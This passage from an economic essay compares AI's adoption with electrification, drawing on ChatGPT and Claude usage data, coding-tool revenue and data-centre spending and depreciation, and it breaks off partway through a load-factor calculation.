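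The third step is broadly correct, but it weakens the fourth. If the web relied on the telephone network as appliances relied on lighting circuits, then the web's counterpart to the lamp was the telephone call. In 1908 few homes had electricity, so a washing-machine manufacturer had to wait for most of its customers to get wiring. Amazon had no such wait, because nearly every American home had a telephone line by 2003. The web may have been as clumsy as the 1908 machine, but that was no reason to expect it to develop over the 40 to 60 years that Bezos gave for the golden age of appliances.

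He also assumed what he wanted to show. Placing the web at the stage electricity had reached in 1908 makes sense only if we already think the web has a long future, and we can't learn that from the history of electricity. For investors, electricity was also not so different from a gold rush. Although electricity had a great future, shareholders in the British companies that bought licences for Brush's arc lamps lost nearly everything.

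Bezos had an obvious interest in the optimistic comparison. He showed the audience old headlines that called his company "Amazon.toast" and "Amazon.bomb", and said that such headlines didn't bother anyone who believed it was still 1908. He was right that much of the web's growth lay ahead, but he could have made the same speech about a technology that was about to fail.

### Ng's "new electricity"

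The computer scientist Andrew Ng made the best-known comparison between electricity and AI in a talk at Stanford University on 25 January 2017 (Synced, *Artificial Intelligence is the New Electricity*, 2017). He said that electricity had transformed almost everything a century before, and that he had "a hard time thinking of an industry" that AI would not transform in the next several years, according to Lynch (2017), writing for Stanford's business school. The comparison is with electricity in general and does not mention lamps.

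Ng claimed that AI would be used broadly, but unlike Bezos and Myhrvold, he did not describe a technology that started with one use and acquired others. His claim could be true even if AI reached every industry at once, with no first use comparable to the lamp. He also expected AI to spread much faster than electricity, which took decades to transform factories.

Ng said adoption might be slow because companies lacked both data and people who could adapt AI to a particular business. "You can't just download an open-source package," he said. His reasoning resembles David's argument that a general-purpose technology needs complementary investment, although Ng still expected results within years.

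The uses that made money at the time were narrower than the slogan suggested. According to *AI is the New Electricity for Business & Society*, a Coursera blog post about another of Ng's talks, all of AI's economic value then came from supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples to turn an input into a simple answer. In the post's example, online advertising, the program takes an advertisement and some information about a user and predicts whether the user will click.

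When Ng spoke in 2017, he was chief scientist at Baidu, a Chinese search company investing heavily in AI. He had also co-founded Coursera, which sells online courses and published the blog post for its business customers. He later founded another education company, deeplearning.ai. In the abstract for *AI is the New Electricity*, a talk at MIT, he promised to discuss "how AI can transform your business". He was selling training to the companies he told to expect a transformation, though that doesn't make him wrong.

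### Replacing a step or redesigning the system

Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, economists at the University of Toronto, argue that AI started narrowly. Wladawsky-Berger (2022) quotes an article in which they compare AI to electricity, which "initially was used only narrowly" before it transformed manufacturing. Their comparison is to factories rather than lamps. In slides about their 2022 book, *Power and Prediction*, Goldfarb presents electrification as two waves. In the first, factories saved energy by using fewer line shafts, and in the second, factories were redesigned.

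The economists call the first kind of change a point solution. In IET's *The AI revolution may take longer than you think*, Goldfarb defines it as inserting a machine into an existing workflow to do one person's task. A system solution changes the workflow itself. The economists regard AI as a prediction technology, in the statistical sense of using available information to fill in missing information. A better prediction is worth more if people can change what they do with it.

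Their main example is the diagnosis of heart attacks. Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer built an AI system from records of 246,265 emergency department visits at a hospital. It was better than the doctors had been at predicting who needed treatment. A doctor who suspects a heart attack can order a stress test, which costs about $4,000, or go straight to catheterisation, which costs about $28,000. In catheterisation, a cardiologist passes an instrument into the heart's arteries and can treat a blockage immediately. The stress test is less invasive but less accurate, and a patient who fails it needs catheterisation anyway.

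As a point solution, the system gives doctors a better estimate of each patient's risk, but they still choose between the same tests. The hospital wastes fewer tests and misses fewer heart attacks. In *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb ask what happens when the estimates become good enough to make some of the tests unnecessary. The table gives the paper's rough values for each choice. The doctor weighs the patient's health against the cost of the tests, while the administrator considers the hospital's profit.

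| Chance of a heart attack | Who decides | Send home | Stress test first | Straight to catheterisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Doctor | $127,500 | $135,915 | $122,000 |
| 15% | Administrator | $0 | $1,808 | $1,725 |
| 50% | Doctor | $75,000 | $125,450 | $122,000 |
| 50% | Administrator | $0 | $8,558 | $9,250 |

When a patient's risk is 15 per cent, roughly the average without the AI system, the doctor and the administrator both prefer to start with a stress test. Now suppose the system sorts patients into those with almost no risk, who can go home, and those with a 50 per cent risk. The doctor still wants a stress test for the second group, but the administrator would rather skip it. One system solution would be for the hospital to stop offering stress tests, and the doctors would then choose catheterisation. But doctors would probably object, regulators might step in, and the hospital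 might have to change its billing or its protection against lawsuits. An administrator who foresees all this may decide not to buy the AI system.

The system's accuracy is an empirical result, but the rest of the example is a thought experiment. Agrawal and colleagues chose the dollar values for illustration and don't report on a hospital that has made the change. McElheran (2026) notes that evidence on AI beyond single tasks is still scarce. The history of electricity gives the distinction some support. In Damron's study, nearly all of the productivity advantage was in cotton mills that ran entirely on electricity, not in those that mixed it with steam or water power.

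The lamp is hard to classify in these terms because it was a point solution for the customer but required a new system from the seller. According to *Electrical futures past*, Edison told newspapers in the summer of 1880 that he had made electric light an economical "substitute for gaslight". To supply that substitute, his companies had to develop new dynamos, mains and meters.

Generative AI is also easy for customers to adopt. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) observes that to many users it is just a new app or website. Unlike the lamp, it could at first run on computers and cloud services that businesses already had.

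Point solutions can also be very profitable. Verafin, a Canadian company that uses AI to detect financial fraud, sold for $2.75 billion in 2020. VentureBeat's *How AI adoption has yet to reveal its real potential* explains that banks were already predicting fraud, so they could use Verafin's AI without changing much else. In the same interview, the three economists say start-ups have an advantage in building new systems because they have no old ones to change.

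They have some stake in that view. They co-founded the Creative Destruction Lab, a non-profit that helps start-ups grow, according to the University of Toronto's *Power and prediction*. In a later paper, Agrawal and Gans disclose paid speaking and consulting based on their research, and a consultant can charge more for redesigning a company than for telling it to buy fraud-detection software. Agrawal also discloses book royalties and shares in technology companies.

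### Light bulb, dynamo or microscope

Baily and colleagues use their contrast between the light bulb and the dynamo to ask how long AI will keep raising productivity growth. If better lighting raises a workplace's output by 2 per cent, and a tenth of workplaces install it each year, it adds 0.2 percentage points a year to growth for ten years and then nothing, though output stays 2 per cent higher.

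The dynamo led to further inventions, and Baily and colleagues describe its effect as a series of overlapping light-bulb effects. Their third example, the compound microscope, made research itself more productive, so that new inventions of many kinds came faster. With invented numbers, the extra growth in percentage points a year might be:

| | Years 1–10 | Years 11–20 | Years 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
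| Light bulb | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Dynamo, with a new round of inventions each decade | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Microscope | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Growth in the first decade would not show whether a technology was a light bulb, a dynamo or a microscope. The dynamo and the microscope would differ only later, when the dynamo's follow-on inventions ran out. Baily and colleagues therefore look at other evidence, including patents and what executives tell investors, and conclude that generative AI has features of both the dynamo and the microscope. They work at the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, and the Federal Reserve Board, neither of which sells AI. They refer readers to the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for a more cautious view.

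Treating the lamp and the electrical system as different kinds of invention is a sensible way to analyse growth, but the two were historically connected, as Baily and colleagues concede in their footnote on power stations. Similarly, a popular AI product could have a limited effect itself while its revenue pays for equipment that has a much larger one. Asking whether AI as a whole is a light bulb or a dynamo overlooks that possibility.

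### Predictions to test

Nye doubts that AI will follow electricity's order at all. Electricity reached one market after another over decades, he writes, whereas digital technology is now reaching almost every part of the economy at the same time. His view and the others lead to predictions that evidence could contradict:

1. If AI follows the lamp, one use should bring in most of the money at first, and its share should then shrink as other uses grow, as lighting's did. If Nye is right, several uses should become large together.
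2. Companies should be able to justify their early spending on equipment by what customers of the first use will pay. If they can justify it only by uses that don't exist yet, AI has no counterpart to the lamp customers who supported the central stations.
3. Later uses should run on the equipment that the first one paid for. If they need different equipment, they will be more like the early streetcars.
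4. AI should already have transformed most industries, if we take Ng's "next several years" literally. Testing this requires a definition of "transformed" that covers more than buying the software.
5. Organisations that redesign their work around AI should gain more than those that add the same AI to existing procedures. Researchers would have to classify the organisations before measuring the gains, because otherwise anyone could dismiss a disappointing project as a mere point solution.
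6. Productivity growth should rise more in industries that use AI heavily. Syverson (2026) proposes this test and lists information, finance and professional services as the heaviest users, with mining, construction, and accommodation and food services among the lightest.
7. If AI is more like the dynamo than the light bulb, it should keep adding to growth after most businesses have adopted it. An earlier sign would be a feedback loop, in which inventions by AI's users lead to improvements in AI, which lead to more inventions by its users. Goldfarb (2025), in *Similarities and differences in the adoption of general purpose technologies*, called this an open question and thought it would take another 20 to 30 years to know the answer.

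## AI's first mass uses, from recommendations to chat and coding

Billions of people were using AI, many without knowing it, before OpenAI released its chatbot, ChatGPT, in November 2022. Search engines, social networks, online shops and email services relied on machine learning, in which a program learns from past examples to make predictions. Facebook had almost 2 billion daily users at the end of 2021 and used machine learning to choose which posts each of them saw first. These systems are the first candidates to consider for AI's counterpart to the electric light.

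### Predictions inside other products

An email company trains a spam filter on messages users have marked as spam and messages they have kept. The program learns which words, senders and links are common in spam. It then estimates how likely each new message is to be spam and hides the likely ones.

Advertising systems predict clicks. Suppose that two shops want the same space on a web page and pay only if someone clicks:

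- A shoe shop bids $2.00, and the system predicts a 1 per cent chance of a click. Showing its advertisement is worth 2 cents on average.
- A bookshop bids 50 cents, and the system predicts a 6 per cent chance. Showing its advertisement is worth 3 cents.

The website earns more from the bookshop, even though the bookshop bids only a quarter as much. A slightly better prediction adds almost nothing to the revenue from one page, but the gain is large over billions of pages. In 2021 Google took in $209 billion from advertising, and Facebook's parent company, Meta, took in $115 billion. Film and shopping recommendations also depend on predicting what each person will choose. Two Netflix executives, Carlos Gomez-Uribe and Neil Hunt, estimated in 2015 that recommendations influenced about 80 per cent of the hours people spent watching Netflix.

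Each of these systems did one task. The same methods and computers could be used for many purposes, but a trained model usually couldn't. A spam filter, for example, only outputs the probability that a message is spam, so a company that also wanted to recommend films had to collect different training examples and train another model.

The systems were also easy to overlook, because users didn't request predictions and weren't billed for them. People noticed a spam filter mainly when it failed. Customers for electric light, by contrast, had chosen it over gas and paid for it.

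In the literal sense, AI's first mass use was some mixture of ranking, recommending, filtering and advertising. The telegraph complicates the history of electricity in the same way, because its customers bought messages rather than current. Similarly, someone who used a search engine in 2015 got results but couldn't use the model behind them for other purposes. It seems fair to make a similar qualification here and call chatbots the first mass use of AI that people could direct themselves.

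The older businesses matter to this history, just as the telegraph did to the history of the electric light. In 2017 researchers at Google, which earned most of its money from advertising, published the transformer, the design behind most of today's chatbots. They had tested it mainly on translation.

### What people ask ChatGPT

Most of the evidence on chatbots comes from the companies that sell them, because those companies have the conversation records. In September 2025 Aaron Chatterji and colleagues at OpenAI, Harvard and Duke published *How People Use ChatGPT*, then the largest study of ChatGPT. They drew 1.58 million messages at random from more than 1.1 million conversations, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary by Andrew Ng's company deeplearning.ai. A language model sorted each message by topic, following written instructions, and no person read the messages.

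Practical guidance made up 28.3 per cent of messages, writing 28.1 per cent and seeking information 21.3 per cent. The differences between these categories are small. In United Nations University's examples, asking for a customised workout plan counts as guidance, while asking what to look for in a health plan counts as seeking information. Chatterji and colleagues also found that 53 per cent of messages were unrelated to work in June 2024, and 73 per cent a year later. Work-related messages also increased, but more slowly. About 40 per cent of work-related messages concerned writing.

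OpenAI has since published a longer data series, produced by applying the same written instructions to a million messages a month. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) examines the files.

| Share of consumer ChatGPT messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
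| Technical help (programming, maths, data analysis) | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Related to work, any topic | 51.6% | 32.2% |

Seeking information and writing now each account for about one in five ChatGPT messages (Southern, *ChatGPT Data*, 2026). The increase in information seeking is smaller than in the 2025 study, where it rose from 14 to 24 per cent of messages in a year (Search Engine Journal, *ChatGPT Study*). The instructions for classifying messages did not change, so the sample or the model applying them probably did. Differences of a few percentage points between topics therefore don't mean much.

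A category's share of messages can also fall while its use grows. Technical help's share fell by about two-thirds, but if total messages tripled, people sent roughly as many technical questions as before. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in mid-2025 and more than a billion by August 2026, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026).

OpenAI reports in *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) that its separate coding product, Codex, is probably drawing technical work away from chat. The data series excludes Codex and all accounts that businesses manage, so OpenAI acknowledges that it understates business and technical use. Those customers are the most important ones to count when asking who pays.

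It is less clear whether individuals have broadened their use or new people have brought new uses. Users aged 18 to 24 sent 39.3 per cent of messages in July 2024 and 30.6 per cent in September 2026, while the share from people over 64 tripled to 2.7 per cent. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that after six months users had doubled the number of distinct tasks they had tried, but that is a running total, which doesn't fall when people stop doing a task. Someone who tries recipes and translation in the first month, then a poem and a tax question over the next five, has doubled her total even if she has given up recipes.

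### Claude's app and its programming interface

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes similar data in its *Economic Index*. The index separates use of the consumer app from use of the programming interface (API), through which other companies' software sends requests to Claude. A customer-service system using the API can send thousands of requests that no person has typed.

For a week in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) matched conversations to tasks in O*NET, an American government database of what people do in each occupation. Computing and mathematical tasks, mostly coding, made up 35 per cent of conversations in the Claude app. Roughly the same subjects accounted for 4.6 per cent of ChatGPT use that September. The classifications differ, but hardly enough to explain such a large gap. Claude attracts more programmers, so neither company's customers are representative of AI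 users in general.

Use of the app became more varied between November and February, as the ten most common tasks fell from 24 to 19 per cent of conversations and personal use rose from 35 to 42 per cent. Anthropic explains this as a normal adoption curve, in which early users favour valuable, specific uses such as coding and later users bring a wider range of tasks. Use of the API became more concentrated, with the ten most common tasks rising from 28 per cent of traffic in August 2025 to 33 per cent.

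One reason is that coding has been moving from the app to the API. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, breaks each job into small requests and sends them through the API. The classifier labels each request separately, so a job with fifty steps can count fifty times. How much coding has left the app is uncertain. Anthropic says computing tasks' share has fallen by 18 per cent since August 2025, but *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) put the share that August at 36 per cent, which is only one point above the February figure.

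Appel and colleagues found that business customers handed over a task with little further involvement in 77 per cent of API use, compared with about half of conversations in the app. The most common API tasks tended to cost more, so price did not seem to deter businesses much.

The same report found that coding made up more than half of Claude use in India, where few people used it relative to the population, and about a third worldwide. Countries with heavier use had a wider mix of uses. This looks like a narrow first use that broadens, and Appel and colleagues write that earlier technologies followed a similar pattern, with early adoption typically concentrated in a few places and tasks. But India's large software industry may also explain its high share of coding, and a comparison between countries in one month cannot show how any of them will change.

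In June, Anthropic (2026) classified conversations by what Claude produced. In chat and Cowork, a product for longer office tasks, explanations made up 17 per cent of conversations, documents and reports 15 per cent, and guidance 11 per cent. Code and other technical work made up about a sixth, half of coding's share under the February method, which classified conversations by task. The two figures differ in method as well as in the months and products they cover. For example, a programmer who asks why a database is slow is doing a computing task, but the June method counts the answer as an explanation.

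### How much of the money comes from coding?

Claude Code and Codex are AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps with limited human direction. An agent asked to fix a bug in a program can search the code, change several files, run the tests and try again if they fail.

Programmers adopted these tools fast. Anthropic says that on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, the proportion of projects with signs of a coding agent more than doubled between late 2025 and the spring of 2026. Claude Code's users spent an average of 20 hours a week with it. The GitHub figure counts projects with any agent activity, so it measures how many teams have started using agents, not how much code the agents write.

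Revenue is a better test of the comparison with lighting. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* reports that Claude Code's run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, had passed $2.5 billion by February 2026. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* puts Anthropic's total run rate that month at $14 billion, so Claude Code accounted for about 18 per cent of it.

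That is a minimum for coding, because other companies sell coding tools that use Claude through the API, and programmers also write code in the ordinary app. These other channels would have had to bring in another $4.5 billion for coding to reach half of Anthropic's revenue, which is quite plausible. They would have needed $9.3 billion for coding to match lighting's 84.6 per cent in 1902, which would leave only $2.2 billion for everything else that people and businesses did with Claude.

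Analysts agree that coding drove Anthropic's growth. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* attributes it to business demand for AI coding, and PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) warns that the company's revenue would narrow if that demand levelled off. PitchBook also puts Anthropic's share of the business market for AI coding at 54 per cent, though this figure doesn't show how much of Anthropic's revenue comes from coding.

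Coding also uses a lot of computing. Anthropic measures it in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Among work conversations in chat and Cowork, building an app took more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, and a typical explanation took about a fifth as many. Suppose that 90 people ask for explanations and 10 build apps:

- explanations: 90 × 0.2 = 18 units
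- apps: 10 × 3 = 30 units

The app builders account for a tenth of the conversations but more than 60 per cent of the tokens. A count of messages, such as OpenAI's series, would not show this heavy token use.

### Three adoption surveys

Surveys cover people and businesses regardless of which company's AI they use. The Census Bureau asks American businesses whether they used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. Until late 2025 it asked only about using AI to produce goods or services, so part of the increase in reported use since then comes from the wider question. The polling company Gallup asks employees how often they use AI in their role. The consultancy McKinsey asks people at large and small companies how much of their organisation's operating profit they attribute to AI.

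| Survey | Who answers | Result, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, reported by Fortune in December | US businesses | About 25% use AI |
| Gallup, third quarter | US employees | 53% use it at least a few times a year, 16% daily |
| McKinsey, published in August | Companies | 37% report any effect on operating profit |

The Census and Gallup results look further apart than they are, partly because the Census Bureau counts businesses and Gallup counts employees. If a town has one factory of 90 workers that uses AI and ten one-person shops that don't, 9 per cent of its businesses use AI, but 90 per cent of its workers are employed by one that does. Gallup also counts an employee who used AI in March and again in October, whereas the Census Bureau counts only use in the past two weeks. And an employee may use a chatbot without the boss knowing.

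About 70 per cent of the employees Gallup counts as AI users don't use it every day, whereas people with electric lamps used them every evening. McKinsey's 37 per cent is also a broad measure, because it includes companies where AI had only a tiny effect on profit. It also depends on managers' ability to separate AI's contribution from everything else that affected profit.

None of the three headline figures shows what people used AI for. In the Census data, use varies widely by industry, and more than 60 per cent of computing and publishing firms use AI, but a publisher might be using it to write advertisements or to program a website. The surveys probably also miss much of the machine learning that came before chatbots. A florist who has an email spam filter and buys advertisements through Google could truthfully tell the Census Bureau that she uses AI, but she would more likely say no.

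### Is chat less concentrated than lighting was?

One way to compare the mix of uses is to calculate an effective number of uses:

effective number = 1 ÷ (sum of the squared shares)

The result is 1 if one use accounts for everything and 4 if four uses have a quarter each. The table applies this calculation to the earlier figures on power companies' revenue and to OpenAI's ChatGPT topics. The ChatGPT results are approximate because they depend on how the smallest topics are divided.

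| | Largest use | Effective number of uses |
|---|---|---|
| US central stations, 1902 | Light, 84.6% | 1.4 |
| US central stations, 1917 | Light, 60.6% | 2.0 |
| ChatGPT, July 2024 | Writing, 34.1% | about 4 |
| ChatGPT, September 2026 | Practical guidance, 28.1% | about 5 |

ChatGPT had a much wider mix of uses in 2024 than power companies did even in 1917, but this comparison depends on how broad the categories are. "Light" covers streetlamps, shop windows and bedrooms. If we separate arc lamps from incandescent ones in New York State's figures for 1890, the largest use drops from 93 per cent of revenue to 54 per cent, and the effective number of uses rises to 2.2. If we merge ChatGPT's guidance and information categories, which could both count as answering questions, the combined category would make up nearly half of messages and the effective number would fall to about 3.

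Claude's use in February can look concentrated or scattered, depending on how tasks are grouped. Computing tasks, counted as one occupational group, made up 35 per cent of conversations in the app, but the ten largest individual O*NET tasks together made up only 19 per cent.

Trends are less sensitive to this, because the categories stay the same from year to year. Rijo (2026), in *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions*, reports that the ten most common of 165 work activities fell from 56.0 to 51.1 per cent of ChatGPT's work requests between early 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, averaged across 74 countries. Chat use is therefore becoming more varied when measured by narrow categories as well as by broad ones.

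When asking who pays for a technology, it makes sense to count customers as one use if they might all leave for the same reason. Cheaper gas threatened electric light in streets, shops and homes, so lighting was one use. A better search engine would take information requests from ChatGPT but wouldn't help anyone edit a letter. By that standard, the comparison in the table is reasonable, and chat is broader than lighting was. The table's remaining weakness is that it compares revenue with messages, many of which come from people who pay nothing.

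### Coding, chat or no counterpart

Coding has the strongest claim to be AI's narrow first use if the test is willingness to pay. GitHub began selling Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, for $10 a month in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT appeared. Coding also shares several of the advantages that put lamps ahead of motors. Companies already spent heavily on programmers, as households had on gas. Programmers could add the AI to the software they worked in and could often check its output by running it. The mix of uses in Claude's app has broadened in a way that fits this account.

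Coding was not a mass use of AI in the way that lighting was a mass use of electricity. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users before Anthropic released Claude Code in 2025, and in July 2024 its users asked for help with writing two and a half times as often as for technical help. Coding agents are more like Chicago's streetcars, which were extremely valuable to the power company but came after electric lighting.

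Chat reached the public first, and people were already using it for many purposes in mid-2024, when good figures begin. That was about a year and a half after ChatGPT's release. The first users may have had a narrower set of purposes, so it is only a reasonable guess that use was broad from the start. Writing was the most common use at first and then lost share, much as lighting did, but it made up only a third of messages when it led.

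A ChatGPT subscription is more like Edison's metered supply, which customers could use for lamps or motors, than like the lamp, because customers can choose what to get from it. They may use it for writing, tutoring or recipes. Treating chat as a single use, and these tasks as the different rooms a lamp can light, stretches the comparison too far because a lamp provides only light in every room.

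The remaining possibility is that AI has no counterpart to electric light, which fits Nye's view that digital technology is reaching many markets at once. By 1902, electric light had the most customers, brought in most of the revenue and used at least half of the energy. With AI, different uses lead on different measures. Ranking and advertising were the first to reach billions of people, chat was the first that the public knowingly used for its own purposes, and coding seems to bring in the most money per user.

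This third view is the most convincing on present evidence, though revenue could still change the picture. If coding turned out to supply well over half of AI companies' revenue from customers, including API sales, it would have played the lamp's financial role without becoming as popular a use. Consumer chat may meanwhile come to depend on advertising. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) notes that the shift towards personal use could help OpenAI's new advertising business. Companies that want users' attention would then pay for much of the public's AI, as they do for search and social networks.

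## Data centres compared with early power stations

A data centre is a building full of computers that serve customers over a network, much as a central station supplied many customers from one set of dynamos. Four American companies, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta, are building a large share of them. Their capital spending was more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald's running tally, *Follow the CAPEX* (2026).

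An early use of AI would play the same financial role as the lamp only if its customers paid for this equipment and later uses shared it.

### Spending and sales in 2026

Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet rent out computers over the internet, which is called cloud computing. Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising. The spending figures in the table come from Fitzgerald and, for Microsoft's quarter, from 陆's Chinese news report *微软最新财报出炉* (2026). The cloud figures come from Amazon's results (2026), Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* and, for Alphabet, Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

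| | Capital spending, July–September | Planned capital spending, 2026 | Cloud revenue, July–September | Cloud growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $220 billion | $46.0 billion | 39% |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion | $30.7 billion | 103% |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $170 billion | $63.9 billion | 30% |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion | – | – |

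These figures cover more than AI. Amazon's plan includes robots and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Microsoft's cloud revenue includes subscriptions to its office software. Part of Google Cloud's growth came from selling complete systems built around Google's AI chips (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*). A customer that buys and operates one of these systems has something closer to an isolated plant than to a central-station supply.

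The three cloud businesses took in about $562 billion at an annual rate, and their owners plan to spend roughly $590 billion in 2026. Pearl Street's investment was larger relative to its revenue. Edison valued the station at $600,000, and its bills to customers for November 1883 came to $109,000 at an annual rate, so the investment equalled more than five years' revenue. Businesses of this kind normally spend before they collect revenue. But Edison's investors did not have to repeat their spending the following year, whereas all three cloud companies expect to spend more in 2027.

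### Present customers and expected ones

Much of the money still comes from older businesses. Alphabet's services division, which includes Search and YouTube, made an operating profit of $39.2 billion in the quarter, compared with $11.1 billion for Google Cloud. Alphabet's capital spending exceeded these two profits combined and equalled 121 per cent of the cash its operations generated. Alphabet borrowed $28.7 billion and sold $12.4 billion of new shares, according to Rijo's *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (2026).

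If ranking and advertising were AI's first mass use, that use is helping to pay for later ones, much as version (b) of the claim describes. But search engines had users and paying advertisers before they relied much on machine learning, and nobody can say how much of Google's $63 billion in quarterly search revenue depends on AI.

Customers have also signed contracts for future service. Microsoft (2026) told investors in July that it had $678 billion of contracted business still to deliver, about 30 per cent of it within a year. Amazon's cloud business had a backlog of $578 billion in October, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026). Signed contracts are much better evidence of demand than a forecast, provided that the customers can pay.

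Microsoft's contracts depend heavily on OpenAI. The total had risen by 84 per cent in a year, from about $368 billion, but excluding OpenAI it had risen by only 25 per cent. Other customers' contracts could therefore be worth no more than $461 billion, even if they had made up all of the earlier total. That leaves at least $217 billion, or nearly a third, for OpenAI. Microsoft's cloud revenue in the year to June was much less concentrated, with nearly 90 per cent coming from customers other than the developers of leading AI models.

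Other spending has no customer yet. Meta told investors that Muse, its AI system, needs a lot of computing to run and will become profitable once it is more efficient and "the revenue lines are at scale". Meta has also agreed to rent data centres in Texas and Louisiana from 2028 and 2029. Alphabet has $1.08 trillion of commitments extending past 2031 (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). Amazon expects its cloud business to grow by at least 40 per cent in each of the next two years, which would take that business's annual revenue from $184 billion to about $360 billion.

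Training makes the division harder still. A company trains a model before anyone can pay to use it, so training resembles the cost of developing the lamp more than the cost of supplying current. The four companies' headline results don't separate equipment for training from equipment for inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests. *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025), by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, with about $5 billion going to research and training and $2 billion to inference. The balance may have changed a great deal since then, because far more people now use OpenAI's products.

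### Networks and chips that already existed

Edison's company had to lay wires to customers' buildings before they could receive current from Pearl Street. OpenAI ran ChatGPT on computers in Microsoft's cloud, and its first users needed only a web browser and their existing internet connection.

Text also uses very little network capacity. A 500-word answer takes up about 3 kilobytes. One minute of video at 5 megabits a second takes up 37.5 megabytes, about as much as 12,500 such answers. Networks that could deliver films to homes could therefore easily carry chat.

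This matters for version (c), the claim that the network built for a first use made later uses possible. Irons and fans ran on the street mains and house wiring that families had paid for to get light. AI companies have not built a comparable network into people's homes. People had already paid for connections so they could make telephone calls, use the web and watch video, which makes AI a later use of that network.

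The chips used for AI also had an earlier use, in video games. To draw a game's scenes, a computer has to work out the colour of millions of pixels many times a second. One pixel's colour seldom depends on its neighbour's, so a graphics chip does thousands of these calculations at once. Neural networks, the programs behind modern AI, mostly multiply large tables of numbers, and the chip can divide up that work in the same way. In 2007 Nvidia, which made graphics chips for gamers, released software that let programmers use the chips for other calculations.

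In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton used two gaming cards to train an AI program to recognise objects in photographs. Training took five to six days, and the program beat its competitors by a wide margin. Gaming still brought in more than half of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2016. By the first quarter of its 2027 financial year, data centres brought in $75.2 billion of the company's $81.6 billion revenue, according to Wang and Chen (2026) in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*.

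Gamers bought enough graphics chips, at high enough prices, to support years of improvement before AI developers needed them in large numbers. Hearing-aid users did roughly the same for the transistor. Graphics chips are a good example of a narrow first use paying for a more general technology, though that first use was games rather than AI.

### How long the equipment lasts

Alphabet said that about 65 per cent of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which generally have useful lives of six years. The rest went on data centres, which have useful lives of seven to 40 years. At Microsoft, short-lived equipment, mainly chips, made up about three-quarters of capital spending that quarter. A year earlier, CIO Dive reported that the share was roughly half. Higher memory prices explain part of the increase. The share can also vary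 with the stage of construction, because companies put up a building before they fill it.

Power stations had short-lived equipment too. Insull replaced his first four steam turbines within a few years. But the wires could serve several generations of machines, and New York's power company kept supplying some customers with direct current, as Edison had, until 2007. The closest counterparts to the wires in a data centre are the building and its grid connection, which account for the smaller share of its cost.

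A server's useful life is an accounting estimate, and companies disagree about it. In early 2025 Amazon shortened its estimate for some servers from six years to five because AI was developing so quickly, while Meta lengthened its own to five and a half. Later that year the investor Michael Burry, who had a financial interest in the answer, argued that two to three years was more realistic and that technology companies were overstating their profits. Amin Vahdat, who runs Google's AI infrastructure and also had a financial interest, said the company's seven- and eight-year-old AI chips were still fully used.

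The estimate makes a large difference. Suppose that a company spends $100 million, of which $65 million goes on servers and $35 million on a building that lasts 25 years. Spreading each cost evenly over its life gives:

- servers that last six years: $10.8 million + $1.4 million = $12.2 million a year
- servers that last three years: $21.7 million + $1.4 million = $23.1 million a year
- a power station in which everything lasts 25 years: $4 million a year

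At these rates, the equipment that the three cloud companies plan to buy in 2026 would cost them $72 billion or $136 billion a year, before interest, electricity and wages. Their cloud revenue was about $43 billion a quarter higher than a year before, or $173 billion a year. If servers last six years, another increase of that size would probably cover the cost of the new equipment. If they last three, it would leave little for anything else. (This is only a rough guide, since not all the spending is on data centres and not all the new revenue comes from AI.)

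A chip can also stop being worth running while it still works. A site whose grid connection supplies 1,000 kilowatts can run 1,000 old chips that use 1 kilowatt each, or 500 new ones that use 2 kilowatts each. If each new chip does eight times as much work as an old one, the site would get four times as much work from the same connection by switching. An owner with spare power would keep the old chips and add new ones, but an owner without it might scrap the old ones early. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in 2025 that the company had been short of space and power rather than chips, according to CRN's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*.

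### Do the chips stand idle?

Load factor, the average load divided by the peak, matters even more to the owner of a data centre than it did to Insull, because the equipment costs so much compared with the energy it uses. Suppose that a chip and its share of the server cost $40,000, last five years and use 1 kilowatt of electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. An hour of use then costs:

- at a load factor of 100 per cent: 91 cents + 8 cents = $0.99
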